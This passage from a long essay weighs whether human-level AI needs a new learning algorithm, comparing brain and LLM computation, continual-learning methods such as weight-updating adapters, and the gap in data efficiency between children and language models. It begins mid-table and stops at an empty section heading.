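| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 2,000 |
| $10^{14}$ | $10^{23}$ | 200 |
| $10^{16}$ (100 operations for each of $10^{14}$ spikes) | $10^{25}$ | 2 |

GPT-4 is now an old model. In a 2025 comment, Greenblatt considers a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, which is a thousand human lifetimes of computation at the middle estimate. On every row of the table, an LLM receives more computation in training than a person does in growing up. If LLMs still cannot do everything people can, the reason is probably not that they receive less computation than a person does in one lifetime.

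A better algorithm would explain the gap, but so would several other things. Evolution gives the brain a head start. People choose what to look at and what to try, so they may get better data than a model that reads whatever text its makers supply. Some of GPT-4's extra computation also went into breadth, since it learned to write in dozens of languages and to answer questions on law, chemistry and programming, which no person has done in 32 years.

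Byrnes goes much further, guessing that one gaming GPU, a graphics chip of the kind found in a home computer, could run human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He expects training to need a thousand times less computation than it did for the LLMs of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. His example card, the RTX 4090, performs at most $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, so it would need more than seven years. In a footnote he says that training on a single card might take "many months". A full year at top speed comes to $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 40 times fewer than the upper bound for a human life. So the single-card guess can be right only if the brain computes much less than the bound allows or if most of what it does is unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes probably believes both to some degree. In practice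 he expects researchers to use something like ten far more powerful chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

A commenter objected that a GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, whereas most synapses in a brain are idle at any moment and the active ones are scattered. A chip runs far more slowly when it has to fetch scattered numbers from memory. Memory capacity may also be a problem. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, a reasonable amount for a gaming card. A computer engineer who commented on a similar estimate counted one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and got 68 terabytes, over 5,000 times more. Until someone knows how the brain stores what it learns, nobody has a good way to choose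 between the two figures, and the guess about one gaming GPU should carry little weight.

### How far the proof reaches

The brain shows that a system whose starting design fits in 750 megabytes can reach human-level intelligence. If the brain performs fewer than about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, it does so with less computation than GPT-4's training took. Some estimates are higher, but on the lower ones, the brain's methods use less computation than today's, and human-level AI need not require ever larger data centres.

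The proof does not show whether the brain's efficiency comes from its learning rule, from what evolution built in, from the regions beneath the cortex, or from the way people gather experience. Only the learning rule would be a missing algorithm in Byrnes's sense. The others could be components that engineers add to an LLM. A more efficient method is also not necessary, because companies could reach the same abilities by using a thousand lifetimes of computation where a child uses a fraction of one.

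Byrnes seems to recognise this limit. His belief that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence is a separate claim, and he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he will not argue for it in that post. Support for it has to come from how current models perform on unfamiliar problems.

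## Can current models learn new concepts while in use?

Byrnes made an argument of this kind in a March 2026 essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. When someone studies an unfamiliar subject for a year, their brain changes, and each month's changes make the next month's material easier to follow. A released LLM's weights stay fixed, so anything it picks up in a conversation has to be held in its activations, the temporary numbers its layers compute from the input text.

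Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a video game. A deep Q network, a type of reinforcement learning program, starts with random weights and gets better at Atari's Breakout over a million steps. Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict every move in the record of those steps, much as a company trains an LLM to predict words. The transformer may well learn to play Breakout, but Byrnes says it would not keep improving for another ten million moves and develop ways of playing that are absent from the record, even if all ten million moves fitted into its input. The deep Q network improves because its weights keep changing, and the transformer would have to use its activations to reproduce the combined effect of those changes. In practice, he argues, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run the learning algorithm itself rather than imitate it.

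He grants that activations can imitate a few steps of learning, so LLMs might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute. He doubts they could match what the same group would do in a hundred years in a sealed building, because by then the people would have invented whole new fields.

The essay's title mentions only imitation, but companies also train LLMs by reinforcement learning. Byrnes holds the stronger view that no kind of training will teach a network with fixed weights to do long-term learning in its activations. The evidence on this stronger view is thin. A version of Llama 3.1 trained by reinforcement learning can improve at an unfamiliar layout of Frozen Lake, a small grid game, with no change to its weights, falling into holes at first and later avoiding them. Byrnes can accept this result because one small grid takes little learning. He is scornful of experiments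 in which a network is given a record of another network's learning and then seems to learn faster itself, because it may simply have picked up the winning strategy from the record. He asks for a case where the record stops early and the network goes on to surpass everything in it. One reader offered such a case but withdrew it after looking at the graph again.

### The linear algebra textbook

Byrnes often makes the point with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Suppose a company removes linear algebra and everything that depends on it from its training data, trains a new LLM on the rest, and then pastes several linear algebra textbooks into the model's input. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or take the subject further.

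His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. To understand that definition, a reader has to know how a matrix acts on a direction, which requires knowing matrix multiplication and, before that, what a matrix is. A newcomer can't understand a sentence from halfway through the book because it relates concepts they haven't learned.

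A student would find the textbook gibberish too on her first day. After some weeks or months of study it would make sense to her, because her brain would have changed. Byrnes thinks the notes she takes are incidental, since if she could send them back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks to understand them. He thinks an LLM is always in the position of that first-day student. It may write pages of notes, but it processes them with the same weights that could not make sense of the textbook. He doesn't think it would help to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two nineteenth-century founders of the subject.

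Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, so he cited indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which he takes as a sign that LLMs mostly use concepts learned from that data. This is weak support, since good data would be worth buying even if a model could also learn from its input. He also cited people working on very original problems, who reported that LLMs became confused and fell back on familiar ideas. The mathematical results that AI produced later in 2026 make such reports less persuasive, though a proof of an old conjecture need not involve a new concept. His best evidence is that LLMs struggle most with large private codebases, which have many interlocking parts that appear nowhere on the internet. But some of that difficulty could come from the length of the code.

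### How far information travels in one pass

The thought experiment depends on a technical limit of the transformer. To produce one word, an LLM runs its calculation once through all the layers, which engineers call a forward pass. At each word of the input, each layer computes a list of numbers from the lists that the layer below has produced for that word and the earlier ones:

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\, h_2^{(l-1)},\, \dots,\, h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

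Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the list for word number $t$ after layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the calculation that the layer's weights define. Information can move forward along the text only by also moving up a layer. The output of layer 7 at the 12th word can influence layer 8 at the 72nd word, but not layer 4.

The longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is therefore about as long as the number of layers, however long the text is. Researchers call this length the serial depth. A model with 100 layers can process thousands of sentences at once, but if it must work out what matrices are, then how to multiply them, then what eigenvectors are, it has to do all of that within those 100 layers. One commenter on the essay applied the limit to learning, saying that in a single pass, a network with $D$ layers can imitate at most on the order of $D$ successive weight adjustments, however it was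 trained. Engineers accept the limit because the design that causes it lets chips train on all the words of a passage in parallel.

A model can carry out a longer chain of steps by writing. After the top layer produces a word, the model adds that word to the input for the next pass, which starts again at the bottom layer. After $T$ written words, the longest chain is about $T \times L$ steps, where $L$ is the number of layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words of reasoning has a chain of up to a million steps.

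The difficulty is that each word carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible words conveys at most 17 bits, while the top layer's list may contain thousands of numbers. Models store the lists for earlier words to avoid recomputing them, but each layer can still use only what the layers below it produced. The lower layers of later passes therefore cannot use the results of the longest calculations, which are stored near the top.

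### Can notes take the place of new weights?

Byrnes's critics accept that a single pass is limited but reply that an LLM can use many passes. One commenter who debated him argued that stored activations can serve the same purpose as updated weights. Suppose a model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation. On later passes, the lower layers process this explanation quickly, and the activations stored at its last full stop may contain a compact representation of the new concept. The model can then use this representation to build the next concept. Pretraining would reward some skill at this, since many documents introduce a term and then use it.

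Byrnes replied that the textbook already explains matrices clearly. The model's notes just add more text, creating what he called an "extended textbook". The model must still understand enough of it in one pass to produce a useful next word. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

The commenter thought reinforcement learning might lead a model to write such a text. Training could reward explanations that suit the model's own lower layers, such as analogies with things it already knows, and reward the model for noticing that an explanation has failed and trying another. This might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that a purpose-built method might be needed. Another reader, who found Byrnes's case convincing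 on the whole, asked whether it would be enough to change the architecture so that the first layer could use the last layer's results for the previous word, and if so, why written reasoning wouldn't also be enough.

So the disagreement is about how much of a new concept a model can easily learn from a good description of it. Neither the structure of the transformer nor success at ordinary work settles that. A reader suggested that Byrnes's argument, if made ten years earlier, would have ruled out LLMs doing programming jobs that take an expert eight hours and involve navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century without sleep, could do those jobs without learning anything new. He may be right, but by that reasoning almost any achievement can count as a new mixture of old knowledge, so only an experiment that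 controls what the model has seen could prove him wrong.

Some critics think the question matters less than it seems. The commenter who defended notes also argued that AI research could be automated without an AI having to learn anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because the field already has well-developed statistics, learning theory and engineering, and many easy improvements remain that need no new concepts. If so, LLMs could lead to human-level AI by helping to invent whatever they lack. But this argument does not address Byrnes's claim about LLMs themselves.

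Companies also replace their models every few months, so a series of models can learn even if no single one does. One reader imagined a model that works for months with a context of 10 million words or word pieces, roughly what a teacher speaks in a year. Its maker would then add the successful work to the next training run. *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that notes and documentation can give a model the information it needs for a job, but argues that real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation.

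### Copying concepts and originating them

A related objection concerns how models get their concepts. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says that children learn to think of chairs largely on their own and only then attach the word "chair" to the concept, whereas LLMs copy the concept from people who have written about chairs. He calls the child's way of getting an idea "originary", even when other people already have the idea.

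Benson-Tilsen also doubts that human writing can teach this ability. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all of the false starts and small judgements that led to them. Much of their thinking is also impossible for them to report.

Demski agreed that LLMs mostly learned about chairs by copying, but said they have a little of the other ability too. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained an LLM on only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen. Demski expected models to get better at this as they grow larger and laboratories work on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to mental elements it already had. He has a point, because a short Python function consists of operations that appeared many times in the model's training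 data. But mathematicians also build new concepts from older ones, and it is hard to say when a combination becomes original.

Demski's other answer was that AI could become dangerous, and could greatly speed up AI research, by drawing out everything that follows from what people already know. Benson-Tilsen thought most researchers never have even one idea of the kind that is missing, so faster routine work would bring those ideas only a little closer. Both men assumed that LLMs did badly at novel mathematics. Demski had found that a model could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, like a good textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked it something slightly unusual. That example is now badly outdated. Benson-Tilsen's claim about chairs is not outdated, but he cites no evidence about children to support it, and it would be hard to test.

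### Changing the weights during use

If fixed weights are the obstacle, one remedy is to update them, but new training tends to overwrite old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first noticed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large models still have the problem, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer.

A common precaution is to leave the original weights alone and add a small correction, known as a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). If $W$ is the table of weights in one part of a layer, the model uses instead

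$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, they contain 64,000 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. Anyone who removes the adapter gets the original model back.

Engineers can store a document in an adapter by context distillation. The model with the document in its input acts as teacher to a copy without it. Training adjusts the copy's weights, $\theta_c$, to solve

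$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, and KL measures how much the copy's answer probabilities differ from the teacher's. This works, but every document needs its own training run.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that makes that run unnecessary. It takes the activations that the LLM computes from a new document and produces $A$ and $B$ in a single pass. The second network has 309 million weights and was trained on millions of examples to make the adapted LLM answer as it would with the document in its input. The researchers tested it on Gemma 2, a small model with about 2 billion weights, using 100 reading-comprehension examples. A score of 1 would equal that of the same model given the passage in its input.

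| Method | Score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 |
| Distillation with 20 practice questions | 0.506 | 129 |
| Distillation with 100 practice questions | 0.650 | 631 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 9 |

Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would outperform Doc-to-LoRA if given hundreds or thousands of practice questions, but would take much longer. With Doc-to-LoRA, the model could also find a four-digit number hidden in documents of 40,000 word pieces, five times what the base model can take in.

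These results do little to answer Byrnes, because the teacher is the same LLM with the document in its input. If that model cannot understand a linear algebra textbook, its adapted copy learns to imitate its confused answers. A model might get around this limit by storing the first chapter in its weights, reading the second chapter with the changed weights, and so on, as a student does. Doc-to-LoRA instead divides a long document into chunks and processes each one independently. When a reader suggested the method to Byrnes as a counterexample, he called it a cool idea but said it was not what he meant by real continual learning.

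Later work has made such methods larger and more practical. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. In a test of recall, the model had a document stored in an adapter and received only the document's preceding words as input. It predicted the next word piece correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. A system that learns every day would also keep accumulating adapters. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining several documents at an intermediate stage to produce one adapter of fixed size. *vSFT* (2026) uses the same kind of network to let an agent update its weights repeatedly from a supervisor's spoken or written comments.

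Other researchers build the changing weights into the model. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module adjusts its weights in response to surprising input, while the main network stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

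In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its marked answers and the means to run itself. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model's edit to its weights raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite Fan and colleagues' paper as a turning point. The model had found a pattern in its activations that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space, and had weakened it. This is striking self-repair, but the model apparently got better at finishing its answers, which is far from acquiring a new concept.

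### Learning one thing after another

Storing one document is easier than learning a series of things and retaining them all. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods on several such series, mostly using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In one series, the model learned to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The best method was self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as a teacher that keeps the new version close to what it had already learned. Only this method finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

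The ranking of the methods changed when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Self-distillation lowered the model's score on facts that had stayed the same from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning updated the changed facts without the same harm to the others. But when the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where any pattern is faint, reinforcement learning made the model worse, while self-distillation brought it to about 62% accuracy on future years. No method handled every kind of change. People cope with all of them, so the study is good evidence of a gap between people and models, at least small ones, but it doesn't suggest that a single algorithm would close that gap.

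Two other studies test more directly whether experience helps learners with later work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models series of realistic tasks. Dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving earlier experience in the input, and the agents often failed to reuse what they had learned. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) used the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The models met 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule returning after a gap. They received one penalty point for every wrong answer and every extra example, and 16 for a failure. The researchers then froze each model and measured how much lower its penalty was than that of the same system without the experience.

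| Model and what it kept | Share saved, familiar rules | Share saved, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a library of programs | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changed weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Only changing a model's weights made new rules clearly easier to learn. The puzzles all draw on the same 160 basic operations, so notes could in principle have helped, but they did not, even when a stronger model wrote them. This fits Byrnes's view that understanding has to be in the weights. But some of the failure was due to poor engineering. GLM-5.3 Flash, working without expert guidance, wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the surrounding software showed it the right one only 40 out of 154 times.

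The gain from changed weights also needs qualifying because, in Benson-Tilsen's terms, the small model copied. It learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, which could already solve most of the puzzles and also had expert guidance. Its score rose from 18 of 100 new puzzles to about 50, but part of what it learned was how to use the software around it, and it had solved 31 without that software. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without the stronger teacher, but those attempts failed.

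### Known methods or the missing piece?

By the four grades of novelty, nearly all of this work is adjustment or added components. The winning method in Continual-ARC combined LoRA with a 2011 method of learning from a teacher. Doc-to-LoRA trains its second network with backpropagation. The idea of letting training discover a method for continual learning, instead of designing one by hand, goes back at least to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023). If such methods lead to lasting, general learning, people who think known methods are enough can fairly count that as support for their view.

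Byrnes's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns models with fixed weights, and backpropagation already makes millions of successive changes to weights whenever a company trains a model. He says that a system of LLMs that kept generating data and training on it would count as real continual learning by the essay's definition. He separately predicts that such a system would never produce useful new concepts. A reader challenged this prediction by citing a new system that had made progress in mathematics in much this way. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without one.

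Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that learns this way without a teacher or an automatic checker. Liu says that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the answer without losing older knowledge. Researchers disagree about how far off that is. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods based on changing weights may be closer than most people assume. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The work published by early December 2026 does not meet Liu's standard, but it is too recent, and mostly done on models too small, to show that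 these methods need a new learning algorithm.

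## How much more data do machines need than people?

A talkative four-year-old has heard perhaps 25 million words, while companies train LLMs on trillions. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data, and people who think an algorithm is missing probably cite the gap in sample efficiency between humans and LLMs more often than any other. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, lists "poor sample complexity" among his reasons for doubting that present systems have the makings of a strong mind.

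### Counting the words

*Growing Up in a Digital World* used recorders and speech software to count the words that adults spoke around 84 two-year-olds. The average was 17,267 a day, ranging from 4,228 to 34,418. At the average rate, a child hears 6.3 million words a year and 82 million by age 13. Other estimates are slightly lower. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* treats 5 million words as up to a year of input, and *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* estimates about 10 million for the first two years.

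For the machine's side, *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent LLM, gives about 12.5 trillion tokens, which are the words and word pieces that a model reads. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, count about 13 tokens for every 10 words of their text. That would make 9.6 trillion words. Since Motif 3 also trained on Korean and computer code, ten trillion is as precise as the figure deserves to be. For an average 13-year-old the ratio is

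$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{words}}{8.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{words}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{5}$$

| Person | Words heard or read | Motif 3's words for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 2, average home | 13 million | $8 \times 10^5$ |
| Aged 13, quietest home | 20 million | $5 \times 10^5$ |
| Aged 13, average home | 82 million | $1.2 \times 10^5$ |
| Aged 13, most talkative home | 163 million | $6 \times 10^4$ |
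| Aged 30, has read an hour a day since 10 | 300 million | $3 \times 10^4$ |

The last row assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and a constant amount of conversation throughout life. It may be the fairest row, since people usually compare an LLM's work with an adult's.

So the gap is about 100,000 to one, give or take a factor of ten. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a human amount of text, give a smaller figure of "well over 10000" to one for a 13-year-old. Their figure is based on Chinchilla, a 2022 model that they say was trained on 1.4 trillion words. Motif 3 was trained on seven times as much, but this doesn't mean that models became seven times worse at learning, because the ratio measures how much text companies choose to use. That may be far more than a model needs for any particular ability.

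### What the ratio leaves out

Language models need much of their training text to learn about more subjects than any one person knows, and some of GPT-4's computation went to the same purpose. A model trained to know only what one person knows would need less text, but nobody has measured how much less.

Children also learn from more than words, and LeCun often points out how much data enters through their eyes. If each of the roughly two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about $10^{14}$ bytes, twice as much as Motif 3's text at four bytes a token. But successive views of the same scene are nearly identical, so most of those bytes add nothing. Children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't account for most of the gap in language, though it may account for a good deal of what children know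 about how objects behave.

Conversation might matter more. The two-year-olds in the home recordings averaged 829 exchanges a day, and in Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank says this rich social context supports children's learning. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* lists other differences that critics stress, including bodily experience, immediate feedback and innate biases. Innate biases are part of what children inherit from evolution, which the ratio counts as zero words.

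People also draw on earlier learning when they take up a new task. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, with far less driving than goes into developing a self-driving car. But a 17-year-old has already spent nearly 90,000 hours awake, learning how things move, what people are likely to do and how to steer a bicycle. Counting only the 50 hours is like counting only the last few documents an LLM was trained on.

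Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with a simple video game of ladders, keys and spikes. People finished it in about two minutes. When the researchers changed the pictures so that nothing looked like a familiar object, it took people more than twenty minutes. Most of their speed in the original game came from what they already knew about ladders and spikes, and only the rest could be due to a better way of learning.

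### A model with a child's share of text

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by giving a model about as many words as a child hears and testing what it learns. The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits training to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. Since 2025 it has also limited entrants to ten passes through the text, because the organisers considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible as a model of childhood.

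BLiMP, the main test of grammar, consists of pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the 100-million-word track of the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% in early May. With 10 million words, less than two years of listening, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports 72.3%, against 65.2% for an ordinary GPT-2-type network. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% for a network with a tenth as many weights as the GPT-2-type one.

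Models learn about the world much more slowly. On EWoK, which tests everyday and social common sense, guessing also scores 50%, and the top score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5%, by the relational-attention model. In another test, the model reads about objects being moved into and out of boxes and has to identify where they are now. After training on 10 million words, the GPT-2 network scored 19.1%, about the same as picking one of five answers at random.

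*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported the same unevenness a year earlier. Some entries matched a 70-billion-weight version of Llama on BLiMP, but all scored below humans on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Progress was also slowing. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 reached by one version of the previous year's winning design, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks.

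The 2025 round tested the conversation hypothesis with a track in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback. The winning model wrote endings to stories and was rewarded according to a Llama model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 network trained only on text. So far feedback has not produced the expected reduction in the data needed, though perhaps a program's scores are a poor substitute for a parent's responses.

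Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models through in-context learning, by giving them instructions and examples, but found that models trained on so little data could not do this reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, some 20 to 50 times what a 13-year-old has heard. Children can pick up a new game from a few examples long before they have heard that much language. But the BabyLM models may have stopped training too early to acquire the ability, since ten passes over 100 million words come to only 1.3 billion tokens. It is unknown whether repeated text helps as much as new text.

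Demski gave BabyLM as his first reason for thinking that poor sample efficiency is not a fundamental fault of deep learning. He said that transformers could reach the level of GPT-2 on a human amount of text, with a few changes to the architecture and more passes over the data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, or around 7 billion words, so by his account transformers could match it with about one-seventieth of the data. Benson-Tilsen replied, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" He is right that GPT-2 was far below a 13-year-old in most respects. But it is now hard to defend the claim that known methods cannot learn grammar from the number of words a child encounters. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from BabyLM's first round that such models do learn robust generalisations about language, though the way they learn them is not a plausible account of the mind.

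In a smaller experiment in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking time. The network learned to match what was in view with the words people were saying. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, while a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet did so about 67% of the time. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* extended the method to recordings from two more children and found that it worked for them too. The networks received transcripts instead of sound, and the test covered only names of visible things, but within those limits an ordinary learning method needed very little data.

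### Spending computation in place of data

BabyLM's cap on repetition makes sense for studying children, but an engineer who has run out of text can repeat it as often as is useful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as useful as new text, after which the benefit fades quickly. It fades because the model overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

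Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far one could get with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Their first remedy was to strengthen weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so discourages memorising. The best setting was up to 30 times the standard one. After that change, larger models were always better, and the error followed a simple law:

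$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The law gives an error of 3.60 for a model with 300 million weights, 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion, and 3.43 for an infinitely large one.

The second remedy was an ensemble, meaning several models that start from different random weights and average their predictions. Each model seems to pick up different regularities in the same text. Three models with 300 million weights each beat the loss of 3.43 that the law predicts for a single infinitely large model. By extrapolation, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match large ensembles of large models. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. When ensembles were used for further training on mathematical web pages, 4 billion tokens gave better results than 73 billion tokens with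 ordinary training.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took this much further with 100 million tokens, or about 77 million words, which is very close to what an average 13-year-old has heard. They used a network with 1.8 billion weights. Every two passes they saved a copy, then raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to drive the network toward a different solution. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. Finally, they fitted a weighting on text that none of the copies had seen and used it to combine the copies' predictions.

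| Method | Total passes | Error | Data a basic model would need for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times as much |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times as much |
| q0, longest run | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times as much |

Strong regularisation and plain averaging, shown in the first row, produced most of the saving. On three question-answering tests, the longest run was equivalent to using about 16 times as much data. But it scored only 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four choices. A typical 13-year-old would probably do much better after hearing the same number of words.

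### Two hours of Atari

Reinforcement learning also once needed far more data than people do. DeepMind trained its 2015 deep Q network on 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 38 days of play. The professional games tester who supplied the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, so the program had more than 450 times as much experience.

In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 Atari games from just under two hours of play. Its median score was 109% of a human tester's, and the mean was 194%. It combined known parts: a network that learns to predict what each move will lead to, a search through those predictions, and an extra training signal that pushes the predictions to match what happens next. Two years later, Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached roughly human level on the same games without search. They used a much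 larger network and trained it many times on each stored experience, with weight decay and periodic partial resets to prevent overfitting.

These results closed a more than hundredfold gap in six years, with no new theory of learning. The comparison makes the programs look slightly better than they are. The 26 games leave out some of the hardest, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which rewards are rare, and a median of 109% means that EfficientZero still scored below the human tester in many of the 26. People also play passably within minutes. But the programs started without the everyday knowledge that people bring to the games, such as what a ladder is.

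### Does size explain it?

A larger network usually learns more from each example. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that larger language models reach the same error with less training text. The reasons are not settled. One likely explanation is that a larger network starts with more random combinations of its inputs, so more of them happen to be close to something useful and need only a little strengthening. Another is that it has more room to store a rare fact without disturbing others.

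Demski's second reason for optimism was that today's models may simply be too small. He compared an LLM to a parrot that has been trained on the whole internet. One of the largest open models of 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for any one word, as The Decoder reports. The brain's 100 trillion synapses are about 60 times the larger number and 2,000 times the smaller. The network in the q0 experiment is smaller than the brain by a factor of 55,000. If sample efficiency keeps rising with size, some of the gap should close as models grow. (For language alone the argument is weaker, since by Millidge's estimate the largest models of 2022 had already caught up with the brain's language areas.)

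The data-limited experiments give this idea only partial support. Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion weights on 10 to 100 million words. Grammar scores soon stopped improving with size, and with the least data they began to fall. Scores on a test of what concepts imply, such as whether a kind of animal shares the properties of animals in general, kept rising for longer. Kim and colleagues removed the decline by tuning weight decay, but under their scaling law, going from 1.4 billion weights to the size of a brain would lower the error by less than 0.04. Taken at face value, this implies that a brain-sized transformer trained on as many words as a child encounters would still not match a child. However, an extrapolation from four model sizes across five powers of ten is fragile, and a small change in average error can accompany a large change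 in some ability.

Researchers have not yet tried giving a model both a child's amount of text and a child's amount of computation. Computation can be increased separately from size. Gülbahar and colleagues built networks that send each word through the same layer 16 or 24 times, which adds computation without adding many weights. At 100 million words, one with 404 million weights had a better average score than an ordinary transformer with 1.2 billion. At the usual six operations per weight and token, the 960 passes of the longest q0 run took about $10^{21}$ operations. On Byrnes's estimate of $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations a second, a brain performs 4 to 40 times as many in its first 13 years.

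### What is left

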